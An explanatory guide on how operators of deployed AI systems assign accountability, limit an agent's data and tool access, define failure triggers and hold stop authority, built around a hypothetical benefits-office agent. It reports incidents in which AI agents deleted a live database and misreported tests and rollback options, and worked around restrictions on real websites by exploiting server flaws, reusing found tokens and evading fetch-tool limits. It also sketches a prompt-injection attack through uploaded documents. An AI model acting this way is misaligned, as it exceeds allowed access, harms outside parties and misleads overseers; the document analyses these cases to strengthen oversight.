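# Accountability and Shutdown Authority for Operators of Deployed AI Systems

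## What does it mean to operate an AI system and to answer for it?

An organisation operates an AI system when it puts the system to work for its own purposes and controls how people use it. A bank that screens loan applications with a purchased model is an operator, and so is an AI laboratory that runs its own model on its own code. Operating an AI system differs from running ordinary software because the system's behaviour can change over time and is harder to predict. Accountability here means that identifiable people must explain what the system did and face consequences for it. Stop authority, or shutdown authority, is the right of a named person to halt the running system without asking permission.

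A hypothetical public benefits office receives 2,000 claims a day and processes them with an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps with limited human supervision. The agent reads each claim, looks up the claimant's records, sorts the claim into a queue and sends the claimant a letter. After the letters have gone out, staff pick 200 of the day's decisions at random and check them against the rules. Nobody in the office looks at the other 1,800, so if the agent gets 20 claims wrong in a day, staff can expect to find about two of them.

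The office is the operator (EU law calls it the deployer). The company that developed and supplies the agent is the provider. Inside the office, the head of claims processing is the system owner, the named person responsible for this one system. The affected people are the claimants, who did not choose the agent.

Real offices are close to this. US states increasingly use AI in their safety-net programmes, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), and advocates warn that there is little evidence of safeguards. Ho, Martin and colleagues describe a state agency that claimed its system had taught itself all the eligibility rules and cleared a massive backlog in a month. Michigan now uses AI on food-aid applications. It earlier relied on an automated system, MiDAS, to find fraud in unemployment claims, and charged more than 40,000 people with misrepresentation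 in the first two years, according to the Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The state demanded roughly five times what they had received in benefits. When its auditor general later reviewed 22,000 of the supposed frauds, 93% were found not to involve fraud.

### Responsibility, authority, accountability, liability

After a failure like Michigan's, people ask who was responsible, and they may mean any of several things. Scholars do not agree on the words either. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats responsibility and liability as parts of accountability. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on algorithmic decision support, separates organisational responsibility from organisational accountability and puts liability under the latter. Porter and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, start from the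 bare sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and find that the actor, the sense of "responsible" and the aspect of the event can all vary. For an operator, the practical way to keep the words apart is by the question each one settles:

- Responsibility: whose task is it?
- Authority: who may decide?
- Accountability: who must explain, and bear the consequences?
- Liability: who pays under the law?

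In the benefits office, these can fall to four different parties. A caseworker is responsible for auditing letters but may have no right to halt the agent, even after finding forty bad ones. The manager of the office's computer systems has that right and can cut the agent's access to outgoing mail within a minute, but isn't responsible for checking letters and won't have to explain them to legislators. The director has to explain the letters to a legislative committee without having read any. If a court orders compensation, the state treasury pays, though nobody there was responsible for checking the letters, could halt the agent, or has to explain what happened.

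Most of these splits are harmless, and any large organisation has them, but accountability without authority is a concern. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, points out that an organisation can hold a person accountable for a process whose design that person cannot alter. Hill cites Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the visible human operator absorbs the blame, as the front of a car absorbs a crash, while effective control lies elsewhere. Suppose the head of claims signs a monthly report on the agent, but only the provider can change its settings and only the director can suspend it. The signature then achieves little beyond giving the organisation someone to blame. Hill's remedy is to keep answerability in proportion to influence and control. *Computer Says No* adds that a person can fairly be called responsible for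 a system's decisions only if they have the skills and knowledge to question those decisions.

Accountability also requires someone to answer to. In political scientist Mark Bovens's widely used definition, which *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* adopts, an actor gives an account to a forum (a court, a supervisor, an auditor), which can ask questions, pass judgment and attach consequences. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, likewise include interrogation and the limitation of power among the preconditions of accountability. On this view, a claimant who phones the office and hears a courteous explanation has received information, but nobody has been accountable to that claimant unless the call can lead to a review that somebody in the office has to respect.

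*Computer Says No* notes that an operator can pass responsibility to someone else but mostly cannot pass on accountability that comes from legislation or an organisational role. The office could hire a contractor to run the daily audit, but it could not send the contractor to the committee hearing in the director's place. This distinction matters even more for public bodies, because they often outsource development to private companies that, as *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) notes, lack political accountability. Under the heading *Accountability*, Australian government guidance asks agencies to make sure that the agency or the relevant decision-maker remains responsible for any decision that involves AI.

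A fair objection to these distinctions is that liability may be enough, because an operator who has to pay for harm will work out the rest. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) calls this partly right, since liability gives organisations a reason to take care. But they have to turn that reason into controls before the system acts, or liability arrives "mainly as a postmortem fact". How strong the controls need to be depends on what the system can do. Light controls would be enough if the benefits agent could only read claims and suggest a queue. Because it sends letters, the controls have to be in place before the first letter goes out.

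### Five decisions

For an operator, that work of translation comes down to five decisions:

1. What may the organisation use the system for?
2. Which data and tools may the system reach?
3. What counts as failure?
4. Who can stop it?
5. Who answers publicly for what it does?

These decisions belong to leaders mainly because each one sets a risk that other people carry, even though engineers and caseworkers know the system better than any director does. If the director of the benefits office tolerates one wrong letter in forty, 50 claimants a day get a wrong letter, and their rent money is at stake. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point by distinguishing "AI subjects", who bear the harm from incidents, from "AI actors", the organisations that provide or deploy the systems and can prevent that harm.

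Their data also suggest that organisations do not see risks to other people without help. They compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described to investors in US securities filings. The filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, which harm the company directly, but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to democratic processes. Securities law requires companies to disclose risks that affect investors, so managers may have known about the others. Still, the comparison shows that a risk process built around the company's own losses includes little of the harm to outsiders. MIT CISR, a business research centre, recommends that companies map decisions by ambiguity and risk because this forces them to state which stakes they accept and who bears the consequences.

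The other reason to define roles in advance is that when the wrong letters come to light, the people responding have partial evidence, a backlog that grows by 2,000 claims a day, and their own careers to think about. That is a bad time to decide how many wrong letters are too many or whether the shift supervisor may switch the agent off, and a worse time to decide who will explain what happened. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, reports that when nobody has defined the roles, the parties tend to deflect blame onto "the algorithm".

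Hill concedes that nobody can specify boundaries perfectly in advance, but suggests that in unfamiliar territory a sensible boundary allows experiments and limits commitments that the organisation cannot reverse. Leaders should then widen or narrow what the system may do based on its observed performance. They do not have to approve each output of an automated operation, because they exercise their authority earlier, when they approve the objectives, thresholds and delegated permissions. The director of the benefits office will never see most of the 2,000 letters, but can decide whether the agent may tell a claimant that a claim has failed or only that it is in a queue.

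Leaders often plan how to implement an AI system before deciding whether it is appropriate to use at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) criticises US state leaders for this.

### What the published checklists contain

Governments, business schools, international bodies and firms that sell compliance services all publish lists of decisions for leaders. The World Economic Forum has a toolkit for company boards, *Empowering AI Leadership*. These lists tend to draw on consultation and on one another. *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), from Australia's National Artificial Intelligence Centre, began as a voluntary standard with ten "guardrails" in 2024. A year later the centre condensed them into six practices, based on national and international ethics principles. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority revised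 its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) after feedback from more than 60 companies. These documents are therefore good evidence of what officials and practitioners consider sensible, but not of whether organisations that follow them do less harm.

Three lists are useful to compare. The Wharton business school's *Operationalize AI Accountability* (September 2025) has six steps and belongs to a series of tools that leaders can learn in under 15 minutes. The Australian guidance comes in a short version for organisations new to AI and a much longer one for specialists. *Who's in control of your business?* (Vincze, 2026), an opinion article in *Newsweek*, proposes three "non-negotiable" controls. Vincze runs a company that sells AI governance services, so it may benefit from the article's advice that boards commission an assessment now.

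| Decision | Wharton | National Artificial Intelligence Centre, short version | Vincze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Written purpose for each system, with red lines | Screening for unacceptable uses; a register of systems and their uses | Inventory of tools, with an owner for each use |
| Data and tools | Nothing | General advice to extend data and security rules to AI | Nothing |
| Failure | Audits for bias and harm, without a threshold | Monitoring for changes in performance, without a threshold | Documented checks of outputs, without a threshold |
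| Stopping | A person or team with "operational authority"; no mention of shutdown | Points where humans can pause, roll back or shut down; no word on who may do so | A named owner with power to suspend unsafe use |
| Public answer | High-level information for stakeholders | The organisation as a whole; channels for complaints | Leaders, in general terms |

All three call for a named person for each system, though Wharton would accept a team. They are weakest on failure and on data and tools, which is a problem because the other decisions depend on those two. Vincze's owner has the clearest power in the table to suspend a system. But without an agreed definition of failure, the owner has to convince others that the situation is bad enough each time suspension might be needed.

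The longer Australian version comes closest to covering everything. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre tells organisations there to document each system's intended uses and foreseeable misuse, to set acceptance criteria before deployment, and to define why they might terminate a system and who is most appropriate to oversee the termination. However, the termination items appear under decommissioning and read more like a plan for retiring a system than for halting one while it is running. IMDA makes leaders responsible for defining permitted uses and limits on an agent's data access, which Wharton and Vincze leave out, and for defining escalation processes, but its list of leaders' duties does not include deciding who may stop a running agent.

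### Renting a model and running one's own

These lists mostly treat "organisations" as alike, but operators differ a great deal in what they can control. The benefits office, which rents the model from a provider, can decide which records the agent reads and whether it sends mail, and can switch the agent off at its own end. But the office cannot see how the provider trained the model, and it may not know that the provider has changed the model until the letters start to look different.

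*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes such a system as a stack of layers, from the underlying computers to the records of what the system did, with different parties holding rights in different layers. Owning the deployed system does not by itself make the office responsible for layers it cannot control. But the layers interact, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may come from the combination of several suppliers' technologies and become apparent only in use, when each supplier knows its own part and commercial confidentiality prevents them from sharing that knowledge. It proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, without reducing the obligations of the system's user.

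People disagree about whether developers or deployers should bear more of the responsibility for an AI system. The US telecommunications agency NTIA collected both sides in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). Developers make the critical early choices and have privileged knowledge of the model. Deployers choose the setting, which determines much of the system's actual effect, and one commenter wanted regulators to concentrate on operators for that reason. NTIA concluded that both should be accountable and should pass information to each other. This seems right for the benefits office, since the provider had no way to know how the office words its letters, and the office could not have tested the model's training.

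An operator that rents its AI system still has ways to make up for what it cannot see. IMDA holds that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, and advises them to demand disclosures, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of the tools it calls. If the supplier will not provide these, the operator can choose another supplier or limit the agent's task, for example by denying it access to sensitive data.

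An operator gains more control as it builds more of the system itself. A company that fine-tunes a rented model, training it further on its own data, also becomes a downstream developer in NTIA's terms. IMDA published a case in which PwC Singapore built its own application for drafting reports. An in-house team watches for changes in the underlying models, while a separate "use case owner" stays accountable for responsible use. A laboratory that runs its own model has the most control, since it is both provider and operator and can retrain the model, restrict it or withdraw it everywhere. It has no supplier to wait for or blame, and no outside customer who might insist on seeing the logs.

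## What may the system be used for, and which data and tools may it reach?

The benefits office should define its agent's permitted use narrowly enough for a caseworker to recognise when a new idea falls outside it. "The agent assists staff with claims" is too broad, because it covers rejecting claims and searching claimants' records for signs of fraud as well as sorting claims into queues. The definition has to state the purpose, the users, the people affected, the decisions the system may make alone, the decisions it may only recommend, and the forbidden uses.

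The people affected need their own entry because they are often not the users, and a system that works well for one group may work badly for another. The office gains little by listing forbidden uses that nobody would try. Fraud detection is worth forbidding because the agent already reads many of the records a fraud search would need, and Michigan's MiDAS system shows how badly automated fraud detection can go wrong.

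The line between deciding and recommending takes the most thought, because an agent's recommendation amounts to a decision if nobody has time to disagree with it. Suppose the agent recommends rejecting 300 of the day's 2,000 claims, and a caseworker needs ten minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for about seven caseworkers. If the office assigns only two, they have less than three minutes per claim, which is too little to check them properly, so in practice the agent is rejecting claims.

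For the benefits office, the first entry might read as follows.

| Part of the statement | Benefits agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Sort new housing benefit claims into queues and tell claimants which documents are missing |
| Users | Claims staff, under the head of claims processing as system owner |
| People affected | Claimants and their households |
| May decide alone | Which queue a claim enters; which standard letter the claimant gets |
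| May only recommend | Rejecting a claim; treating a claim as urgent |
| Forbidden | Rejecting, cutting or ending a benefit; looking for fraud; handling any other benefit |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if the claimants, the tools or the model change |

### How a use outgrows its approval

A system's use tends to expand in small steps that each look sensible. For example, in March a director approves an AI agent for housing benefit claims. In May a supervisor also uses it for disability claims to clear a backlog. In July a technician connects it to the payments system so that letters can include a payment date. In September the provider replaces the model. The agent is now processing disability claims with access to the payments system, although nobody decided on that combination.

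All three changes should require a new approval. The office's audit results don't apply to a new population, because staff collected them on housing claims, which involve different documents and rules. A new tool can make each error more harmful even if the error rate stays the same. A misread claim that used to lead to a wrong letter can now lead to a missed payment. A new model version can change how the agent handles the same claims.

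The new approval can be simple. For a new model version, the office could keep a few hundred past claims with known correct answers, run the new version on them and compare the results. To do that, it needs advance notice from the provider and, ideally, the option to stay on the old version for a few weeks. The system owner alone can approve smaller changes, such as rewording a letter. If every small edit had to go to the director, staff would soon stop reporting them.

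Drift can also happen without any technical change. Caseworkers who have seen a thousand good recommendations may stop reading the claims behind them. The office can check for this by recording how often caseworkers overrule the agent and how long they spend on each case. If they almost stop overruling it and the time per case drops to seconds, the agent is making decisions that the statement reserves for people. The approval therefore has an expiry date as well as a list of changes.

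### The supplier's limits

An operator that rents a model must also follow the supplier's usage policy, which lists forbidden uses. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including essential government services, without human review. A benefits office that let its agent reject claims without human review could therefore break its contract even where state law allowed the practice.

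The US Defense Department and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a public dispute over such limits in early 2026. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In a statement on February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the company's bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons and that the law has not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. Department officials replied that they had no interest in either use, but that a supplier should not restrict the military beyond what the law requires. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the department would label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged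 the government in court.

Few customers can punish a supplier like that, so the case is a poor guide to how an ordinary dispute would end, but it is still useful to other operators. The parties disagreed about the wording of the permission even though the department said it did not intend either use, so an operator should compare its own statement with the supplier's policy before signing and again whenever the policy changes. Trump's order also gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that leaving a supplier can be hard once a model is part of daily work.

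### Access, one permission at a time

A permitted use records what the operator wants the system to do, but it can't prevent the system from doing other things that its access allows. The usual rule for setting access is least privilege, which means that each program gets only the access its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this rule for computer security in 1975.

The office starts from the permitted use and asks what each task requires. To sort a housing claim, the agent needs to read the claim, the claimant's address and the list of documents received, but not bank details. It also needs to change one field, the queue, and send letters. The office blocks access to everything else, including data that might be useful later.

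An agent with write access can damage records, and even one with read-only access can leak them if it can send information out. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls the combination of private data, outside content that may contain hostile instructions, and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". The benefits agent has all three, because it reads claimants' records, opens documents that strangers upload, and sends mail. A dishonest claimant could upload a document with hidden text that tells the agent to include somebody else's details in a letter. The office can't stop people from uploading documents, but it can let the agent access only the record of the claimant whose claim is open and send mail only to the address on file.

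Anthropic's documentation page *Web fetch tool* describes a similar restriction on how Claude reads web pages. Claude may open only addresses that the user has supplied or that earlier searches and pages have returned. It may not write its own, because such an address could carry private data to whoever runs the site. Even so, Anthropic advises against using the tool where Claude handles sensitive data alongside content from untrusted sources.

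Each agent should also have its own identity, meaning its own account on the office's computers, as Singapore's framework advises. It is easier to let the agent work under a caseworker's login, but then it inherits everything that the caseworker can do, and the logs attribute its actions to that person. Credentials, the passwords or keys that open the account, should expire after hours or days. A key that someone copies or forgets about then becomes useless without anyone having to remember it, and staff who renew the keys have a regular reason to ask whether the agent still needs them. (Cancelling them early is also one way to stop an agent.)

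Staff should test new versions of the agent on a copy of the claims system with invented claimants, and the agent's test account should have no access to the live system. In the live system, caps on volume and spending limit the damage from errors that nobody foresaw. For example, if a bug makes the agent send the same letter repeatedly, a cap of one letter per claimant per day ensures that each claimant receives no more than one that day. Developers can set such caps in the tool itself. The example settings for the web fetch tool in *Claude API* (Willison, 2025) include a maximum of five uses.

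Finally, actions that the office can't undo should wait for a person's approval. This works only for a small share of actions because, as with recommendations, the person needs time to review each one. A letter about missing documents can't be unsent, but a second letter can usually correct it, so the agent may send it without approval. A caseworker should approve each rejection, because a claimant may be unable to pay rent before any correction arrives.

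### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, the software investor Jason Lemkin. He had spent nine days with the agent building a web app for a database of business contacts. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin built the app entirely on Replit and kept the database there too, so the agent that wrote the experimental code could also reach the real data.

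Lemkin had instructed the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025) and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, the agent received repeated instructions not to make changes and reportedly produced fabricated test results and fake data. According to the agent's later messages, a rollback, which would restore the earlier database, was impossible. That was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data (Fortune, 2025).

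Most of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database. In the same post, which LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that this "should never be possible". Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and built a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without putting live code at risk. According to Tom's Hardware, Masad also indicated that a code freeze would hold in future.

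Of these changes, the separation matters most, because it would have protected the live data regardless of what the agent did or how Lemkin worded his instructions. Better rollback limits the damage after a deletion. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" attracted a lot of attention but is weak evidence about the cause. Its false message about the rollback matters more in practice. If Lemkin had believed it, the data might have been lost for good, so an operator should check the system itself, and never rely on the agent, to find out what can be restored.

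### Why a missing permission is stronger than a prohibition

Lemkin told the agent not to change the live data, but the agent was still able to change it. Such an instruction works only if the agent follows it every time. If the benefits agent follows an instruction 99.9% of the time, and the instruction applies once per claim, the agent still breaks it about twice a day. Hostile text in an uploaded document may also override the instruction. Withholding access works however the model behaves and however the instruction is worded, because the payments system rejects requests from an account without access.

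Prohibitions also require someone to think of each forbidden action beforehand. In one Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions" (Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026), and the model sent an invented tip through a police form. A browser that could open pages but not submit anything would have blocked the tip, as well as most logins and purchases. It would also have prevented many of the tasks that Anthropic wanted to test.

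Operators can often enforce a prohibition by limiting what a tool can do. For example, the benefits office doesn't want its agent to tell claimants that their claims have failed. It could put this rule in the agent's instructions, but a mailing tool that offers only three approved letters, none of them a rejection, would enforce it better. Instructions are still necessary for things that no tool can check, such as which queue suits an unusual claim.

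### Claude on other people's websites

The police tip was one of several cases Anthropic disclosed on October 9, 2026, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the actions into four kinds: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

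Bot Mutiny describes several cases. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens, which serve as passwords for software, in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map. During a researcher's statistics project, the same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the agency's fee. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude submitted forms on another government site when it should have stopped before submitting them.

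Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The important point for operators is that a single permission allowed a great deal. Anthropic had never given Claude the keys to a county's map server, but Claude could find them through the internet access it did have. An agent with open internet access can use whatever other organisations have failed to secure, and no operator can list all of that in advance.

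The company responded mainly by removing access. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and it is moving its internal agents onto centrally managed computers with strong containment. It is also changing how it trains Claude, but it acknowledged that training alone is not enough, at least in the short term. An operator that rents the model rather than training it has even more reason to rely on restricting access.

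Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company's report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected, so outsiders cannot work out how common the behaviour is. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate would probably be much lower in ordinary office work, since the exercise called for hacking and the testers had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The institute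 no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

Operators can also wrongly believe that a system lacks a permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. When Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for such cases, it missed a further set that had also had access, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. A restriction can also have a gap in its design. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in the web fetch tool's protection against leaks, whose design Willison had admired.

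An operator should test its restrictions by logging in as the agent and attempting what the agent should be unable to do. It can also add a control that checks actions as the agent attempts them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones, which watches for models that probe the edges of a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because a classifier can miss things, it works better as a supplement to withholding permissions than as a replacement.

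### Do tight limits defeat the purpose?

Organisations use agents to save people's time, and an agent that has to ask before every step saves very little. Some work also needs broad access. According to Rijo, Anthropic had deliberately enabled internet access in some evaluations to grade Claude on real-world tasks, and the company gives up some of that knowledge while the suspension lasts. If most of the October cases began when Claude could not finish a task as given, a badly fitted limit may also lead to more workarounds. An agent that meets an obstacle needs a legitimate alternative, such as a button that passes the claim to a caseworker.

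The usual reply is that access can start narrow and widen as evidence accumulates, much as Hill recommends adjusting a system's permissions to its observed performance. This suits repetitive work. Ten of the office's daily audits cover 2,000 decisions. If staff find no errors in them, a statistician's rule of thumb (three divided by the number of checks) gives about 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 0.15%, or three claims a day. On that evidence, the director might reasonably let the agent mark claims as urgent without asking.

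The agent's record is evidence only about the tasks it has already done. Sorting two thousand claims well shows almost nothing about how it would handle payments. Before adding a payments tool, the office would have to run the agent on a test copy, or let it propose payments for some weeks while caseworkers make them. The office also has to start gathering evidence again when the provider changes the model. Adding permissions is easier than removing them, because staff come to depend on what the agent already does.

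A track record is less informative for open-ended work such as programming or research, where every task is different. It is better to choose limits that barely hinder the work. With Replit's separation of databases, for example, the agent can still build, break and rebuild an app as fast as before, using data that can be lost without harm. The objection is strongest when the task requires a live system, as in Anthropic's tests on real websites. The operator then has to decide whether the benefit justifies a risk to people who never agreed to take part, and Anthropic has decided for now that it doesn't.

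The benefits agent does repetitive work on known records, so tight limits cost the office little. Its second entry might look like this.

| Permission | Benefits agent |
|---|---|
| Read | The open claim, the claimant's address, the list of documents received |
| Write | The queue field on that claim; a note to the caseworker |
| Send | Three approved letters, only to the address on file |
| No access | Bank details, the payments system, other claimants' records, the internet |
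| Identity | Its own account, with credentials that expire every night |
| Testing | A separate copy of the claims system with invented claimants |
| Limits | 2,400 letters a day, one per claimant per day; a fixed monthly budget |
| Human approval | Every rejection; any letter outside the approved three |
| Way out | Pass the claim to a caseworker, with the reason |
| Widening | One permission at a time, by the director, after a trial of that permission |

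The limit of 2,400 letters a day leaves room for days when the office sends more than the usual 2,000. If claims rise permanently, the head of claims will have to ask for a higher limit, and the director will then learn that the agent is handling more people than the office originally approved.

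## What counts as failure, and how much evidence justifies a stop?

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do its job badly. The benefits office therefore needs a failure definition, which is a written statement of the results or behaviour that count as the agent failing. Each failure also needs a trigger, the evidence that permits or requires someone to stop the agent. "The agent must be accurate and fair" is too vague, because the head of claims could not use it to decide what to do about 31 wrong letters in one day.

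The office needs at least five triggers, because a check designed for one kind of failure usually misses the others.

| Failure | Example at the benefits office | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable act | The agent sends one claimant's records to another | One confirmed case |
| Error rate above the limit | The share of claims in the wrong queue or with the wrong letter rises above 1% | 16 errors in 1,000 audited claims |
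| Unequal errors | Claimants who apply in a second language get more wrong letters | Four errors in 100 audited claims from that group |
| Use outside the permitted purpose | The agent handles disability claims | Any such claim in the agent's log |
| Loss of monitoring | Staff stop auditing, or the logs stop recording | Two working days without an audit, or one hour without logs |

A leak of records needs its own trigger because one leak among 2,000 claims is a rate of 0.05%, far below any limit the office would set for errors. Staff only have to confirm that the leak happened, preferably from the mail server rather than the agent's own report. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives AI developers an example of such a threshold: demonstrable evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. One case would be enough to act on, without estimating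 a rate. The list of intolerable acts should be short, though, because staff will soon stop taking the triggers seriously if every misspelt name halts the agent.

A good overall score should not make up for an intolerable act. *Right-to-Act* (2026) gives the example of an online platform whose AI system proposes to suspend a user's account. An ordinary risk score would allow the suspension because of repeated flags, past suspicious activity and a high confidence score. Under the paper's protocol, the suspension goes ahead only if every required condition holds. Otherwise the case waits, goes to a person or prompts a request for more information. For the benefits agent, a caseworker's approval is a required condition for every rejection, however confident the agent is.

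Averages also hide harm to small groups. Suppose 5% of claimants apply in a second language, and the agent's error rate for them rises from 1% to 5%. The overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.2%, and at 200 audits a day staff would need more than 80 days to detect that increase reliably. If they track the group's error rate separately, they need to audit only about a hundred of its claims. That takes ten days if the 200 daily audits are chosen at random, since about ten will be from the group, or two days if staff audit 50 of the group's claims each day.

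Use outside the permitted purpose is a failure even when the results are good. If the agent sorts disability claims correctly, an accuracy audit will find no errors, so staff have to search the log for claim types the director never approved. Gradual drift is harder to catch. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an assistant that moves beyond its task one reasonable step at a time. No single step warrants a stop, so staff need a trigger based on patterns across many steps. In one study it cites, a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

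If the auditors are all ill, the office has no evidence of whether the agent is working or failing, so missing evidence has to be a trigger in itself. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a graded response. When an AI system acts faster than its overseers can detect and correct problems, the first step is to slow it down or hold back its outputs until they catch up. If harm has already occurred, the system should halt and not resume until people have reviewed everything it did during the gap and fixed the cause. During a day without audits, the benefits office could let its agent keep sorting claims but hold the letters.

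None of these triggers would catch an agent that is no better than the process it replaced. For public bodies, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests a sunset clause, under which the body evaluates the system after, for example, three years and considers abolishing it if the results are disappointing. The benefits office could do a similar evaluation when the agent's approval expires after 12 months.

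### Why the definition comes before deployment

Staff can recognise a rise in the error rate only if they know what the rate was before, so the office has to measure it during a trial. It also has to set the limit before anyone sees the live results, because a manager who knows there were 15 errors could set the limit at 16 to avoid a stop.

Vague commitments allow the same discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one AI developer's policy on pausing at 25%. The developer had promised to "pause development when necessary", and the reviewers wanted it to decide beforehand exactly what would trigger a pause.

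The office should also write next to each limit what the agent has to stop doing once it crosses that limit. According to *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, public bodies in Britain choose their own measures within their legal duties, but the rules seldom specify what happens after a failed check. Legal definitions of a serious incident don't specify this either, because they mostly determine when a company must report harm that has already happened.

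No list of failures will be complete, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers also let people restrict a system manually when it has not crossed any of the thresholds.

### Detecting a doubled error rate

Suppose the agent's error rate rises from 1% to 2%, so it gets 40 claims a day wrong instead of 20. Staff who audit 200 claims a day will find four errors on average, up from two. But even at the 1% rate, they would find four or more on about one day in seven by chance, so a single day's audit is weak evidence that the error rate has risen.

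How many cases they need depends on which mistakes the office will accept. Say it accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that one test in twenty signals a rise when the rate is still 1%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the formula for the number of cases, n:

n = [ (a × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

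Here p₀ is the normal error rate (0.01) and p₁ the raised one (0.02). The values a and b come from the normal distribution. For a 5% false-alarm rate a is 1.645, and for an 80% chance of detection b is 0.842. The calculation runs as follows:

- 1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.1637
- 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.1179
- (0.1637 + 0.1179) / 0.01 = 28.16
- 28.16² ≈ 793

Auditing 793 cases at 200 a day takes four days. The agent gets about 20 extra claims wrong each day, or about 80 in total. The auditors check one claim in ten, so they find about eight of these errors, and about 72 claimants are left with an error that nobody has noticed.

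The formula slightly underestimates the number of cases needed because the normal distribution fits small counts poorly. With 800 cases, staff would raise the alarm at 13 errors, and the exact false-alarm rate would be about 6%. NIST gives a correction that adds 1/(p₁ − p₀), or 100 cases, which extends the test into a fifth day. Five full days of audits with an alarm at 16 errors in 1,000 claims meet both targets, so the table uses that limit.

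The office can get an answer sooner by paying for more audits. At 400 audits a day, the original calculation gives a wait of two days, with about 40 extra errors in that time. Large faults also show up quickly. If the error rate jumped to 5%, one day's audit would probably reveal it.

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. An office that runs a new test every four working days runs about 60 a year and can expect three false alarms. More frequent checks produce more false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) examined drift detectors, which are programs that look for changes in data, by running each one daily for 30 days. One of them, PSI, raised an alarm on nearly all 30 days when it had fewer than 200 cases. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of checks. It greatly reduced false alarms in three other detectors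 but also made them less sensitive. Spreading 5% over 30 checks would raise the number of cases the benefits office needs from 793 to about 1,680.

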